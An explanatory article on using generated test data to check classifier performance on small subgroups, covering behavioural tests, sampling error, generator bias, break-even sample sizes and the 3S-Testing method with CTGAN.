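# Synthetic test data for checking classifiers on small subgroups

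## What is a behavioural test, and why do small subgroups defeat it?

Synthetic test data are artificial examples made to check how a machine-learning model behaves. Testers can use them on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as malignant or benign for a photograph of a skin lesion. A classifier can do well on a population as a whole but badly on a small subgroup, and small subgroups have the fewest real test examples.

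Developers usually judge a classifier on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept apart from the training data. They compare the classifier's outputs with the labels and report one number, often accuracy, which is the share of outputs that match. That number can hide large differences between groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) recounts the Gender Shades study's finding that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. To see such a gap, a tester has to examine a subgroup, the part of the population that shares stated attributes, such as women over 80. The test examples that belong to one subgroup form a slice. A slice made up wholly or partly of synthetic examples is a generated slice, and the model, template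 or simulator that produces the examples is a generator.

### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test checks a model's outputs on inputs chosen to exercise one stated behaviour, without looking inside the model. The idea comes from software engineering, where it also goes by the name of black-box testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) carried it over to language models in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a method and a software tool called CheckList. The tester fills in a matrix. Each row is a capability that the model ought to have, such as coping with negation, typing errors or names, and each column is a type of test. There are three types, illustrated here for a classifier that rates the sentiment of messages about airlines:

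- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. "I didn't love the food" should come out negative.
- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should leave the output alone. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet should not change its sentiment.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should push the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

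Only the minimum functionality test needs a label for every example. The other two compare outputs before and after a change, so a tester can run them on unlabelled text. The scheme also applies to other kinds of data. For example, a tester might require that adding an emergency admission to a patient's record never lowers the risk predicted by a readmission model.

In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran tests of all three types on Google's commercial sentiment service. It failed 76.4% of the negation cases, 20.8% of the cases where a location was changed and 34.6% of the cases with an added negative phrase. The models tested then are long out of date, but their results still show how much behavioural tests can differ from ordinary test scores. A version of the language model BERT, trained further on film reviews, correctly classified 91.5% of the real review sentences containing a negation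 but failed 84.8% of generated sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

The same work included a small user study of whether the method helps testers. Eighteen people with some training in language processing, split into three equal groups, each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they judged worth fixing. Those given a list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs. Those given both the list and templates that fill in sentences automatically wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2. The templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, while the number of bugs found rose only slightly. With only six people per group, the evidence is limited, but it suggests that most of the gain came from deciding what to test, and little from the number of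 cases. The team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment service also tried CheckList, in a session of about five hours, and found many bugs it had not known of in a model it already tested heavily.

Later test suites, such as HateCheck for hate-speech detectors, follow the same pattern. But a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. All the commercial services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

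### The arithmetic of a small slice

Suppose a tester wants to know how accurate a readmission model is for women over 80. The standard method is to take the slice of the test set that belongs to the subgroup and average the scores over it. For a subgroup S with n examples in its slice D, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} M(f(x),y)$$

where f(x) is the classifier's output for the input x, y is the label, and M is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many test sets it would average out at the true accuracy A. But the tester has only one test set, and estimates from different test sets scatter around A. The usual measure of the scatter is the standard error, √(A(1 − A)/n). With 20 examples and a true accuracy of 80% it is √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.089, or about 9 percentage points.

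A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% will score 90% or higher on about one in five samples of 20 examples, and 70% or lower on about another one in five. The standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so a tester needs 400 examples to reduce it to 2 points.

Twenty is a realistic number. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) used test sets of 2,100 rows from the Adult census data in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, which introduced the 3S-Testing method for generating table rows. The two smallest race groups each make up about 1% of the data, so each has roughly 21 rows in a test set. They also point out that models tend to be least reliable on small groups, where evaluation is also least accurate.

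Subgroups that combine several attributes are even smaller. Herlihy and colleagues give the counts for a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The last column below adds the standard error for each count, assuming a true accuracy of 80%.

| Slice | Patients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| Women | 2,689 | 0.8 points |
| Women over 80 | 620 | 1.6 points |
| Hispanic women over 80 | 6 | 16.3 points |

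Of the 32 combinations of gender, age band and race or ethnicity in these data, eight have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. A classifier that is right 80% of the time will make no mistakes in about a quarter of samples of six patients. Some measures use even fewer cases. The false negative rate, for example, counts only patients who returned to hospital, so it is undefined if none of the six did. As Herlihy and colleagues note, analysts often leave such groups out or merge them into a category like "other", so the results don't show how the model performs on each group.

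Reporting a confidence interval is more honest than reporting a bare percentage, but the textbook interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is unreliable with samples this small, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If a model gets all 20 examples right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, as if the tester knew the accuracy exactly. If the score is slightly below perfect, the interval extends above 100%. They also measured coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value over repeated samples. Even with 100 examples, the coverage of 95% intervals was only 92.5%.

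Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an older formula that works better in small samples. For 16 correct answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%. This range fairly reflects the uncertainty left by 20 examples, and the classifier could be anywhere from poor to rather good.

A subgroup can be so small that no test result could be conclusive. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, studied audits that compare how often a model gives a favourable decision to one group and to everyone else. In their example, a model refuses 90% of the population. A group then needs at least 35 members, all refused, before the data can show at the usual 5% significance level that the model disadvantages the group. Their measure concerns decisions, not accuracy, but having too few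 cases limits tests of accuracy in the same way. Statisticians are still working on the problem. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, start from the observation that estimates using only a group's own labels are imprecise when there are few labels.

### Two uses of a generated slice

If a test set includes six Hispanic women over 80, a generator can produce six thousand more synthetic examples of that subgroup. The conclusions a tester can draw from them depend on the question the tester is trying to answer.

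A generated slice can show that a failure exists if each example is valid by itself. The example must be a record that a real patient could have, it must have the attributes that the tester requested (subgroup membership), and its label must be correct (label validity). In an invariance or directional test, the expected relation between the two outputs replaces the label. The tester can look for awkward cases, because it does not matter how common such patients are. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes this kind of check in terms of a "contract", an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a stress test on specially designed inputs can prove false. If the contract is that one more emergency admission never lowers the predicted risk, a single valid pair of records in which it does is enough to disprove it.

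A good reason to test in this way is that average scores give too little weight to rare and severe errors, as Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*. They say that a system with 99% accuracy may have serious vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%. But a single error is informative only where the behaviour should hold without exception, because every imperfect classifier misjudges at least one woman over 80. Errors that recur across many variants of the same case are better evidence of a repairable fault.

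A generated slice can also be used to estimate how often the classifier fails in the subgroup. This requires everything the first use requires, and the slice must also be representative, meaning that the generated examples occur in the same mix as real members of the subgroup. Suppose that 90% of women over 80 have an ordinary record, on which the model is 85% accurate, and 10% have a complicated one, on which it is 35% accurate. The true accuracy is then 80%. A generator that produces the two kinds in equal numbers will give an estimate of 60%, even if nothing is wrong with any single record. Generating 10,000 records reduces the standard error to half a percentage point, but the estimate stays close to 60%.

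The BERT figures above show how much the two kinds of result can differ. The model failed on 84.8% of the generated sentences that ended in a negation, but on 8.5% of the real review sentences that contained one. The comparison is rough because the generated sentences were about flights and the real ones were about films. Still, the 84.8% failure rate is good evidence that the model mishandles a common construction, though it would be a very poor estimate of how often the model errs on negated sentences in general.

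*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on synthetic survey respondents, points out that a synthetic sample can match the population mean and still be wrong for every subgroup if the errors cancel out. It adds that thirty human respondents from a subgroup are too few to support a strong conclusion for or against the synthetic ones. Testers turn to synthetic data when they have few real examples from a subgroup, so the same shortage makes the synthetic data hard to check.

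### What the tester settles before generating anything

Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a test case in software engineering as the conditions to test and the criteria for passing. For a subgroup test, that means specifying five items: the definition of the subgroup, the expected output, the metric, the decision threshold and the pass mark. In the diabetes data, for example, the subgroup might be women over 80, and the expected output a referral to a follow-up programme for those who return to hospital within 30 days. The metric could be the false negative rate, which here is the share of returning patients whom the model fails to refer. The threshold would be the score at which the hospital actually makes referrals, and the model would pass if the rate was at most 20%.

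Testers choose the subgroup first because choosing it after seeing the results makes false alarms more likely. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against this in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging models that lets the user set a minimum group size in advance. Other methods, such as Domino, search the data for failing slices. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues report that Domino missed over 60% of the coherent failing slices in their experiments. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, treat that search as a separate step and note that synthetic data can enlarge a small slice once the test exists.

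The choice of metric needs care because the tester controls the mix of labels in a generated slice, and some metrics depend on that mix. Take a classifier that catches 80% of positive cases and correctly clears 90% of negative ones. Its precision, the share of its positive calls that are right, is 89% if half of the examples are positive but 47% if only 10% are. Sutariya and Petersen advise against comparing groups on measures that shift with the base rate, the share of examples that are positive. These measures include the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives caught.

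Whether a model passes a test can depend on whether the test specifies a threshold. In a case study on chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen applied one threshold to all patients and found a significant gap between racial groups in how often the model correctly withheld the label "No finding" from patients who had a finding. They found no significant gap in how well the model's scores ranked patients, which does not depend on a threshold. The groups had similar ROC curves, but the shared threshold put them at different points on those curves. A tester who checked only the ranking would have passed a model that treated the groups differently at the threshold used.

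Finally, the pass mark has to allow for sampling error. Ferrara and colleagues object to fixed marks because the same mark applies to a group of 10 as to a group of 10,000. When they split the COMPAS criminal-justice data into training and test sets in 20 different ways, one small group failed a fixed mark in about half of the splits. A tester can instead require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the mark. This is hard to achieve with real data alone. With a 90% accuracy mark and a 95% Wilson interval, even a classifier that makes no errors needs at least 35 examples to pass.

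## How can generated examples tell a tester more than the few real ones they came from?

In 3S-Testing, the method for table rows mentioned above, a tester trains a generator on the test set itself, uses it to produce thousands of new rows for the small subgroup, and runs the classifier on them. If the test set holds 20 women over 80, all the data behind the new rows come from those women and the rest of the test set. Van Breugel and colleagues concede that "there is no new information added to the system", yet they find that the generated rows can give a more accurate estimate of the classifier's performance than the real ones. They can do so because the generator also makes assumptions about how data behave where it has seen few examples, and these improve the estimate if they are roughly right but worsen it if they are wrong.

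### Where a gain can come from

*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what generated data can add. The paper studies simulated molecules, but its argument covers any generator fitted to a fixed dataset. A trained generator makes its output from its training data and random noise, so the output can't contain more Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from data, than the training data. The real data therefore set a minimum variance for every unbiased estimate, and adding generated examples doesn't lower it. For a classifier's accuracy on a slice of n examples, with no assumption linking the subgroup to anyone else, the ordinary slice average already reaches this minimum, which is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy.

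Huang and colleagues compare generation to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. If a generator only resampled the 20 real rows, the classifier's measured accuracy would approach its accuracy on those 20 rows as the number of draws grew. To do better, the generator has to smooth the data, which introduces bias.

*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) shows how much an assumption can improve an estimate, using the example of finding a parabola's minimum from ten noisy points. Taking the lowest point gives a poor estimate. Fitting a parabola to the points gives a much better one, because the fit adds the knowledge that the curve is a parabola. The assumptions built into a generator are weaker, and are mostly about smoothness.

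The most important assumption in subgroup testing is that patterns carry over from one group to another. The ordinary estimate for a group of 20 in a test set of 2,100 rows uses only those 20 rows, while a generator learns from all 2,100. Van Breugel and colleagues illustrate this with a common class and a rare class whose points lie along curves of the same shape. The generator learns the shape from the common class, so it only has to use the few rare examples to estimate the distance between the two curves. Other estimators can also use data from the larger groups in this way without generating new data.

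Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) describe borrowing of this kind in general terms in a review, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*. They write the quantity of interest for group r as

$$\theta_r = \theta_0 + \delta_r$$

where θ₀ is what all groups share and δᵣ is the group's own departure from it. Setting every δᵣ to zero pools the groups completely, which biases the result for any group that really differs. Estimating each δᵣ from the group's own data alone brings back the noise of the small slice. Most methods fall somewhere in between.

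The other source of gain is pretraining, which brings in data from outside the test set and so removes the limit set by the test set. Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Curated LLM* with GPT-4, a language model. They gave it 20 records of Covid-19 patients in Brazil, along with a description of the task and of each column. The 20 records included nobody aged 40 or under, but GPT-4 produced records for such patients that overlapped with those in a large real sample. TVAE, a table generator trained on the 20 records alone, produced records close to those it was trained on. Without the descriptions in the prompt, a score for how realistic GPT-4's records were fell from 0.41 to 0.13, well below TVAE's 0.33.

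The experiment measured how well the records worked for training classifiers, and the gains were largest for the smallest groups. For an ethnic group with at most one member among the 20 patients, training on GPT-4's records raised accuracy by 8.7 points over training on the real records, while training on TVAE's lowered it by 2.0 points. A classifier can often learn well from data with some wrong labels, but in a test each wrong label either counts against a correct output or hides an error. Seedat and colleagues expected GPT-4 to get some labels wrong, and they discarded records whose labels disagreed with a model trained on the real data. A tester who did the same might discard records of the unusual patients on whom the classifier fails.

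### Bias, variance and the break-even size

For a real slice, the expected squared error is simply the square of the standard error:

$$E_{\text{real}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The error of an estimate from m generated examples has three parts, following a decomposition that Huang and colleagues derive:

$$E_{\text{gen}} \approx b^2 + v + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

Here b is the bias, the average gap between the classifier's accuracy on the generator's output and its true accuracy p. The fitting variance v reflects how much the result would change with a different test set or another training run. The last term is the noise from drawing a finite number of examples, and it shrinks to zero as m grows. The other two terms don't depend on m, so increasing m can't remove the error they contribute.

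Ignoring v for the moment, the generated estimate is as good as a real slice of size

$$n^* = \frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

With fewer real examples than this break-even size, the generated slice has the smaller expected error. With more, the real slice does.

| Bias of the generated estimate | Break-even size at 80% accuracy | Break-even size at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,600 | 475 |
| 2 points | 400 | 119 |
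| 5 points | 64 | 19 |
| 10 points | 16 | 5 |

If a classifier is 80% accurate, a generator with a bias of 5 points estimates that accuracy as well as 64 real examples would, and one with a bias of 2 points does as well as 400. An estimate from 20 real examples has a standard error of about 9 points, so even a mediocre generator can give a better one. But an estimate that is 7 points off, though better than the one from 20 real examples, is still too rough for most decisions.

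These figures are also optimistic, because fitting variance is never zero. If a generator has a bias of 5 points and its result also varies by 5 points (one standard deviation) from one fit to another, the break-even size falls from 64 to 32. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) attributes the high variance of estimates from a single synthetic dataset to fitting variance, since they depend on one draw of the generator's parameters. Huang and colleagues show that an unbiased generator has a fitting variance at least as large as the minimum set by its training data, so a generator can beat the best unbiased estimate from those data only if it is biased.

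Physicists have measured the gain directly, because they use generators to replace simulations that take a lot of computing. *GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) introduced the amplification factor, which is the number of real events a generator is worth divided by the number it was trained on. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) describes a simple case in which a generative adversarial network (GAN) was trained on 100 events. In a GAN, one neural network produces examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The first 1,000 generated events were worth about 200 real ones, and generating more never raised the total above about 300. Fitting the correct formula to the same 100 events was worth 500 real ones. In the molecular simulations of Huang and colleagues, the best generator's estimates were as accurate as estimates from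 2.5 to 5 times its training data.

These results make a moderate gain believable, but they concern whole distributions, and a small subgroup is only a small, rarely sampled part of one. Diefenbacher and colleagues warn that a network can't learn features too fine to be visible in its training data. They also say that amplification with conditioning is unexplored. Conditioning means telling a generator which attributes or label its output must have, and testers rely on it to obtain a chosen subgroup.

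In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) looked for the subgroup size at which a small real test set becomes as accurate as a generated one. Their classifiers detected Covid-19 in chest CT scans. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model pretrained on general images, which they trained further on CT images. They scored the classifiers on both test sets by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, and compared the results with scores on a large real sample. For subgroups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real test set, the generated estimates were off by 0.081 on average and the real ones by 0.183. For larger subgroups, the generated estimates were off by 0.178 on average and the real ones by 0.070.

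Images from the same patient are not independent, which helps explain why a threshold of 1,500 looks far higher than the table suggests. The small test set had about 90 images per patient, so 1,500 images represent only about 17 patients. The comparison also favoured the generator, which had trained on 62,829 images from the pool that supplied both the small test set and the large sample. A tester with only the small test set would have far less to train on.

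### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Generating examples costs little, so a tester may be tempted to generate a great many. Suppose that the true accuracy is 80% and the generator's bias is +5 points, so that the classifier scores 85% on its output. If the tester treats the generated examples as real and computes the textbook 95% interval, typical results look like this:

| Generated examples | Typical 95% interval | How often the interval contains 80% |
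|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% to 92% | about two times in three |
| 1,000 | 83% to 87% | about one time in a hundred |
| 10,000 | 84% to 86% | practically never |

The expected error falls slightly as m grows, but the interval narrows much faster, and it narrows toward 85%. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) describes the same problem for language models that simulate survey answers. More simulated answers reduce the simulation's noise but not its mismatch with human answers, so generating too many leads to overconfident conclusions. The paper therefore limits the number of simulated answers according to how well the model matches people. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025), on financial data, mentions a cruder rule of thumb from resampling methods: generate about as many points as the original sample held. Such limits keep the interval from becoming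 too narrow, but they don't make the estimate more accurate.

Training several generators and comparing their results reveals variance from fitting, but not errors that all the generators share. When van Breugel and colleagues cut subgroups to fewer than ten real rows, their intervals from several generators spanned 10 to 20 points, a useful warning to collect more data. But Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that a poor choice of network affects every member of such an ensemble in much the same way, so the spread doesn't show it. If all the generators also share one test set, chance quirks in that set affect all of them too.

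Synthetic data can give a stable estimate with a large error, as it did for one race group in the Adult census data. Van Breugel and colleagues used a table generator called CTGAN, and its accuracy estimates were off by only about 1 point for each of the two smallest groups. For a group that makes up 9% of the data, the estimate was off by 17.6 points, with a spread of 0.3 points. At 80% accuracy, a tester would expect an error that large from five real examples, but the test set had about 190 from this group.

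### When borrowing from the majority misleads

The readmission model again provides an example, with invented numbers. Among patients in general, an emergency admission in the past year is a good predictor of readmission within 30 days, and a classifier that relies on it is right 90% of the time. Most women over 80 follow the same pattern, but many of those who live alone return without any earlier emergency, and the classifier is right about only 40% of the women who live alone. If they make up 30% of the subgroup, the classifier's true accuracy on the subgroup is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%.

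A generator trains on a test set with 20 women over 80, six of whom live alone. The set also includes about 2,000 other patients, for whom living alone makes little difference. The generator fails to learn that it matters for women over 80, so when it produces women over 80 who live alone, their labels follow the majority's rule. Each record looks plausible and has every attribute the tester requested. The classifier scores 90% on this slice because its outputs follow the same rule as the generated labels.

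In the next table, the share of the subgroup that follows its own rule varies. The last column gives the number of real examples that would give the same expected error, again ignoring fitting variance.

| Share following its own rule | True accuracy | Accuracy on the generated slice | Bias | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | no limit |
| 10% | 85% | 90% | 5 points | 51 |
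| 30% | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 8 |
| 50% | 65% | 90% | 25 points | 4 |

The generated slice gives the same reassuring 90% in every row. This estimate is right when the subgroup is like the majority, but then the tester had little to worry about. The estimate's error grows as the subgroup differs more from the majority, so it is largest when the classifier serves the subgroup worst and the test matters most. A generator that kept half of the exceptions would halve the error in each row, but the error would still grow with the difference.

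The 20 real examples may not expose the problem. If a classifier's true accuracy on a subgroup is 75%, the 95% Wilson interval from 20 real examples will still include 90% about four times in ten. Borrowing from other groups also tends to be greatest for the groups with the least data. Bi and colleagues explain that partial pooling pulls a group's estimate further towards the shared pattern when the group has less data. This helps keep the average error low, but it makes estimates for the smallest subgroups depend most on the assumption that those subgroups resemble the rest.

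Real generators do lose this kind of detail. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026) compares generators for medical records on a dataset whose true structure was known. One of them did well on the population as a whole, but every generator's errors in estimating risk increased when the results were split by subgroup. Bi and colleagues list typical ways this happens. Variational autoencoders, such as TVAE, can blend distinct groups together. GANs can leave out rare kinds of case while their overall scores remain good. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, usually have a setting for how strictly the output follows the request, and a strict setting can reduce the variety within the subgroup. A slice of typical members is likely to be an easier test than the real subgroup.

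### When poor examples make a sound classifier look bad

Generated images can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If they contain artefacts or lack fine detail, the classifier may misjudge them even though it handles real images well. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 16,761 real CT images and an equal number of generated ones with a matching mix of patients. Accuracy was 99.6% on the real images and 98.7% on the generated ones, so the error rate more than tripled, from 0.4% to 1.3%. The MCC fell from 0.984 to 0.949.

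Part of the gap came from the decision threshold. The classifiers scored generated images somewhat differently from real ones, and the default threshold of 0.5 worked poorly for the generated ones. In a separate analysis, a threshold chosen on real validation images reduced the gap in MCC from 0.047 to 0.026. Choosing the threshold on the generated images reduced it further, but Ibrahim and colleagues advise against this because it hides how much performance is lost when generated images replace real ones.

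A tester who saw only the generated result might reject a good classifier or spend months trying to fix a fault it doesn't have. The two biases can also occur in the same slice, where smoothed labels raise the score and poor images lower it. A score that looks about right could then come from two large errors that cancel out.

### Why the tester cannot simply measure the bias

All of these calculations assume that the bias is known. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) argues that a gain of unknown size is useless, because the analyst can't say how much more precise the result has become. It also argues that the gain may differ between regions of the data, so a figure for the whole population may not hold for a subgroup.

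Measuring the generator's bias on the subgroup itself takes more real examples than the generator replaces. To detect a bias of 5 points at 80% accuracy, a tester would want a real estimate with a standard error of about 2.5 points, which takes 256 real examples. An estimate from a generator with that bias is only as accurate as one from 64 real examples. A tester with enough real examples to detect the bias would do better to estimate accuracy from them directly.

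Researchers measure the bias of synthetic tests using subgroups that are large in some dataset. They give the generator only a few members and hold back the rest as a reference sample to approximate the truth. The bias they find is specific to one generator, subgroup and classifier, and applying it to another case requires a further assumption. Ibrahim and colleagues treat their threshold of 1,500 images as a first guess, to be checked against real data for each new generator and metric.

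## How are table rows generated for a chosen subgroup, and how accurate are the estimates?

3S-Testing (synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing) works on tables in which each row is a person and each column is an attribute, so a tester can usually define the subgroup using existing columns.

### The procedure

Van Breugel and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Train a conditional generator on the whole test set, including the labels. The tester does not need the classifier's training data.
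2. Ask the generator for rows that belong to the subgroup. In their experiments each subgroup received as many generated rows as the largest subgroup had real ones.
3. Run the classifier on the generated rows, compare its outputs with the generated labels, and average the scores as for a real slice.

The generator fills in the label like any other column, and no person checks it. The label's validity therefore depends on how well the generator has learned the relation between the label and the other columns.

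A variant, 3S+, adds the real rows of the subgroup to the generated ones. With n real and m generated rows, its estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat{A}_{3S+} = \frac{n\,\hat{A}_{\text{real}} + m\,\hat{A}_{\text{gen}}}{n+m}$$

In the Adult census data, the largest race group has about 1,800 of the 2,100 test rows, so m, the number of generated rows, is about 1,800 for every group. Real rows get half the weight for the largest group but only about 1% for a group with 21 rows. Suppose the generated estimate for that small group is 10 points too high. Even if the accuracy measured on the 21 real rows is exactly right, including them lowers the estimate by only about 0.1 points. 3S+ therefore gives almost the same estimates as 3S for the groups that most need a test.

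### How CTGAN produces a requested category

The experiments used CTGAN, which Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues designed for tables with unbalanced categories (*Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, 2019). In 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns they examined, one category accounted for more than 90% of the rows. An ordinary GAN tends to drop the rare categories in such columns. Their absence barely changes the overall distribution, so the GAN's second network, which compares generated rows with real ones, can hardly detect it.

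CTGAN uses a conditional vector to generate rows with a chosen category. The vector has one position for every category of every discrete column, and the tester sets the requested category's position to 1 and all the others to 0. The generator takes this vector and random noise as input and produces a full row. The network doesn't guarantee that the row will match the request, so training adds a penalty that grows as the generator gives the requested category a lower probability. The generator gradually learns to produce rows that contain the requested category.

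The training procedure also shows rare categories to the networks more often. At each step it picks a discrete column at random, then picks a category in that column with probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's frequency. The next table applies this rule to the five race groups in an Adult test set.

| Share of the data | Rows in the test set | Share of draws when the race column comes up |
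|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,806 | 33% |
| 9% | 189 | 23% |
| 3% | 63 | 18% |
| 1% | 21 | 13% |
| 1% | 21 | 13% |

In these draws, a row from one of the smallest groups appears about 35 times as often as a row from the largest. The generator therefore trains on the small group more often, but the repeated rows add no new information, and the generator may learn chance features of the group's 21 rows along with the real pattern.

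The original conditional vector marks only one category in one column, so a tester can't directly request a subgroup that combines attributes. The tester could request women and discard everyone under 80. If the generator kept the proportions of the diabetes data described earlier, about 23% of the women it produced would be over 80, but only about one in 450 would be both Hispanic and over 80. Adding a column that marks membership of the combined subgroup lets the tester request it directly, though the generator still has only six real members to learn from. The penalty also applies only to the requested column, so a row's other values can still be typical of the majority.

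### How close the estimates came

Van Breugel and colleagues used five datasets: the Adult census data, Covid-19 patients in Brazil, seriously ill hospital patients, bank customers, and a survey of drug use. They split the Adult data into 8,400 rows to train the classifier, 2,100 test rows and a reference sample of 19,600 rows. They repeated the experiment ten times with a different test set each time, and measured how far each estimate was from the classifier's accuracy on the reference sample. For small groups, the generated rows gave closer estimates than either the real test rows or model-based metrics, a statistical method used as a second baseline. The estimates from generated rows also varied less between test sets.

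An appendix lists the errors for each race group in the Adult data for three generators: CTGAN, TVAE and a normalizing flow (a network that turns random noise into data through reversible steps). The errors below are in percentage points.

| Share of the data | CTGAN | Normalizing flow | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.28 | 16.25 | 25.93 |
| 9% | 17.64 | 26.35 | 35.40 |
| 3% | 2.96 | 20.50 | 24.05 |
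| 1% | 1.14 | 27.14 | 33.00 |
| 1% | 1.03 | 26.04 | 37.69 |

When a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from a slice of 21 real rows is off by about 7 points on average. Those real rows would have given far better estimates than either of the other two generators. The comparison puts these two at somewhat of a disadvantage, because all three generators trained for the same number of passes and at the same learning rate, without individual tuning. Xu and colleagues, who designed both CTGAN and TVAE, found the two competitive with each other, so TVAE's errors here probably reflect a poor fit and could be much smaller with other settings.

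The very small errors in the last two rows also need some caution. A group that makes up 1% of the data has only about 200 rows in the reference sample, so at 80% accuracy the reference figure itself has a standard error of almost 3 points. CTGAN's estimates were within about a point of the reference figure, but they may not be within a point of the true accuracy.

Another appendix directly compares the generated rows, the mixture and the real rows for seven types of classifier. For this comparison, CTGAN trained on the classifier's 8,400 training rows instead of the test set, so it had about four times as much data as the real slices. The table gives the average error over the seven classifiers, in points.

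| Share of the data | Generated rows (3S) | Generated and real rows (3S+) | Real rows | Classifiers for which 3S beat real rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 6.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2 of 7 |
| 9% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2 of 7 |
| 3% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 7 of 7 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 6 of 7 |
| 1% | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 5 of 7 |

Generated rows gave more accurate estimates than real rows for the groups with about 20 to 60 test rows, but mostly less accurate ones for the group with 190. This fits the break-even calculation in the previous section, where a bias of 4.4 points at 80% accuracy corresponds to about 85 real rows. For the smallest groups, the gain was largest in the worst cases. With an AdaBoost-type classifier, the worst estimate from real rows for one 1% group was off by 19.9 points, while the worst from generated rows was off by 2.0.

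For the largest group, however, two of the real-data errors are too large for sampling to explain. The errors were 9.2 points for the random forest and 10.0 for the bagged trees, while five other classifiers had an average error of about 1.1 points, close to what sampling would produce with 1,800 rows. The random forest and bagged trees fit their training rows very closely, so an overlap between those rows and one of the other sets could produce errors this large, but the published figures don't establish the cause. The main results for single attributes come from a random forest, so they may overstate how inaccurate real slices are.

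The main result for intersections, such as race combined with sex, raises a similar difficulty. Over three classifiers, the average error was 11.90 points for 3S and 20.29 for real rows alone. An appendix gives about 13 and 21 points over seven classifiers. But van Breugel and colleagues scored only intersections with at least 100 rows in the test set. With 100 rows, sampling alone gives an average error of at most 4 points, whatever the true accuracy, so most of the 20 points must come from something other than having too few rows. The reported improvement is therefore weak evidence that generated rows make up for a shortage of data. An average error of 11.9 points is also large, about what seven real rows would give for a classifier with 80% accuracy.

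### Why a small divergence can go with a large error

Van Breugel and colleagues chose among generators with fidelity measures, which quantify how close generated data are to real data. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for distributions that do not overlap. CTGAN scored 0.03 and the normalizing flow 0.09. Despite this seemingly small difference, the error for the largest group was 0.3 points with CTGAN and 16 points with the flow. To check that this was not a coincidence, they corrupted generated data by increasing amounts and measured the classifier's accuracy on it. Small increases in the divergence produced large errors.

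Part of the reason is mathematical. The gap between a classifier's accuracy on real and on generated rows can be as large as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. This distance is limited only by the square root of the divergence:

$$|A_{\text{gen}} - A| \le TV \le \sqrt{2\,JSD}$$

So a divergence of 0.03 over whole rows still allows an error of up to 24 points, and 0.09 allows up to 42. If the measure compares one column at a time, this limit no longer applies. For example, shuffling the labels among the rows leaves every column's distribution unchanged but destroys the relation between the labels and the other columns, which the classifier relies on.

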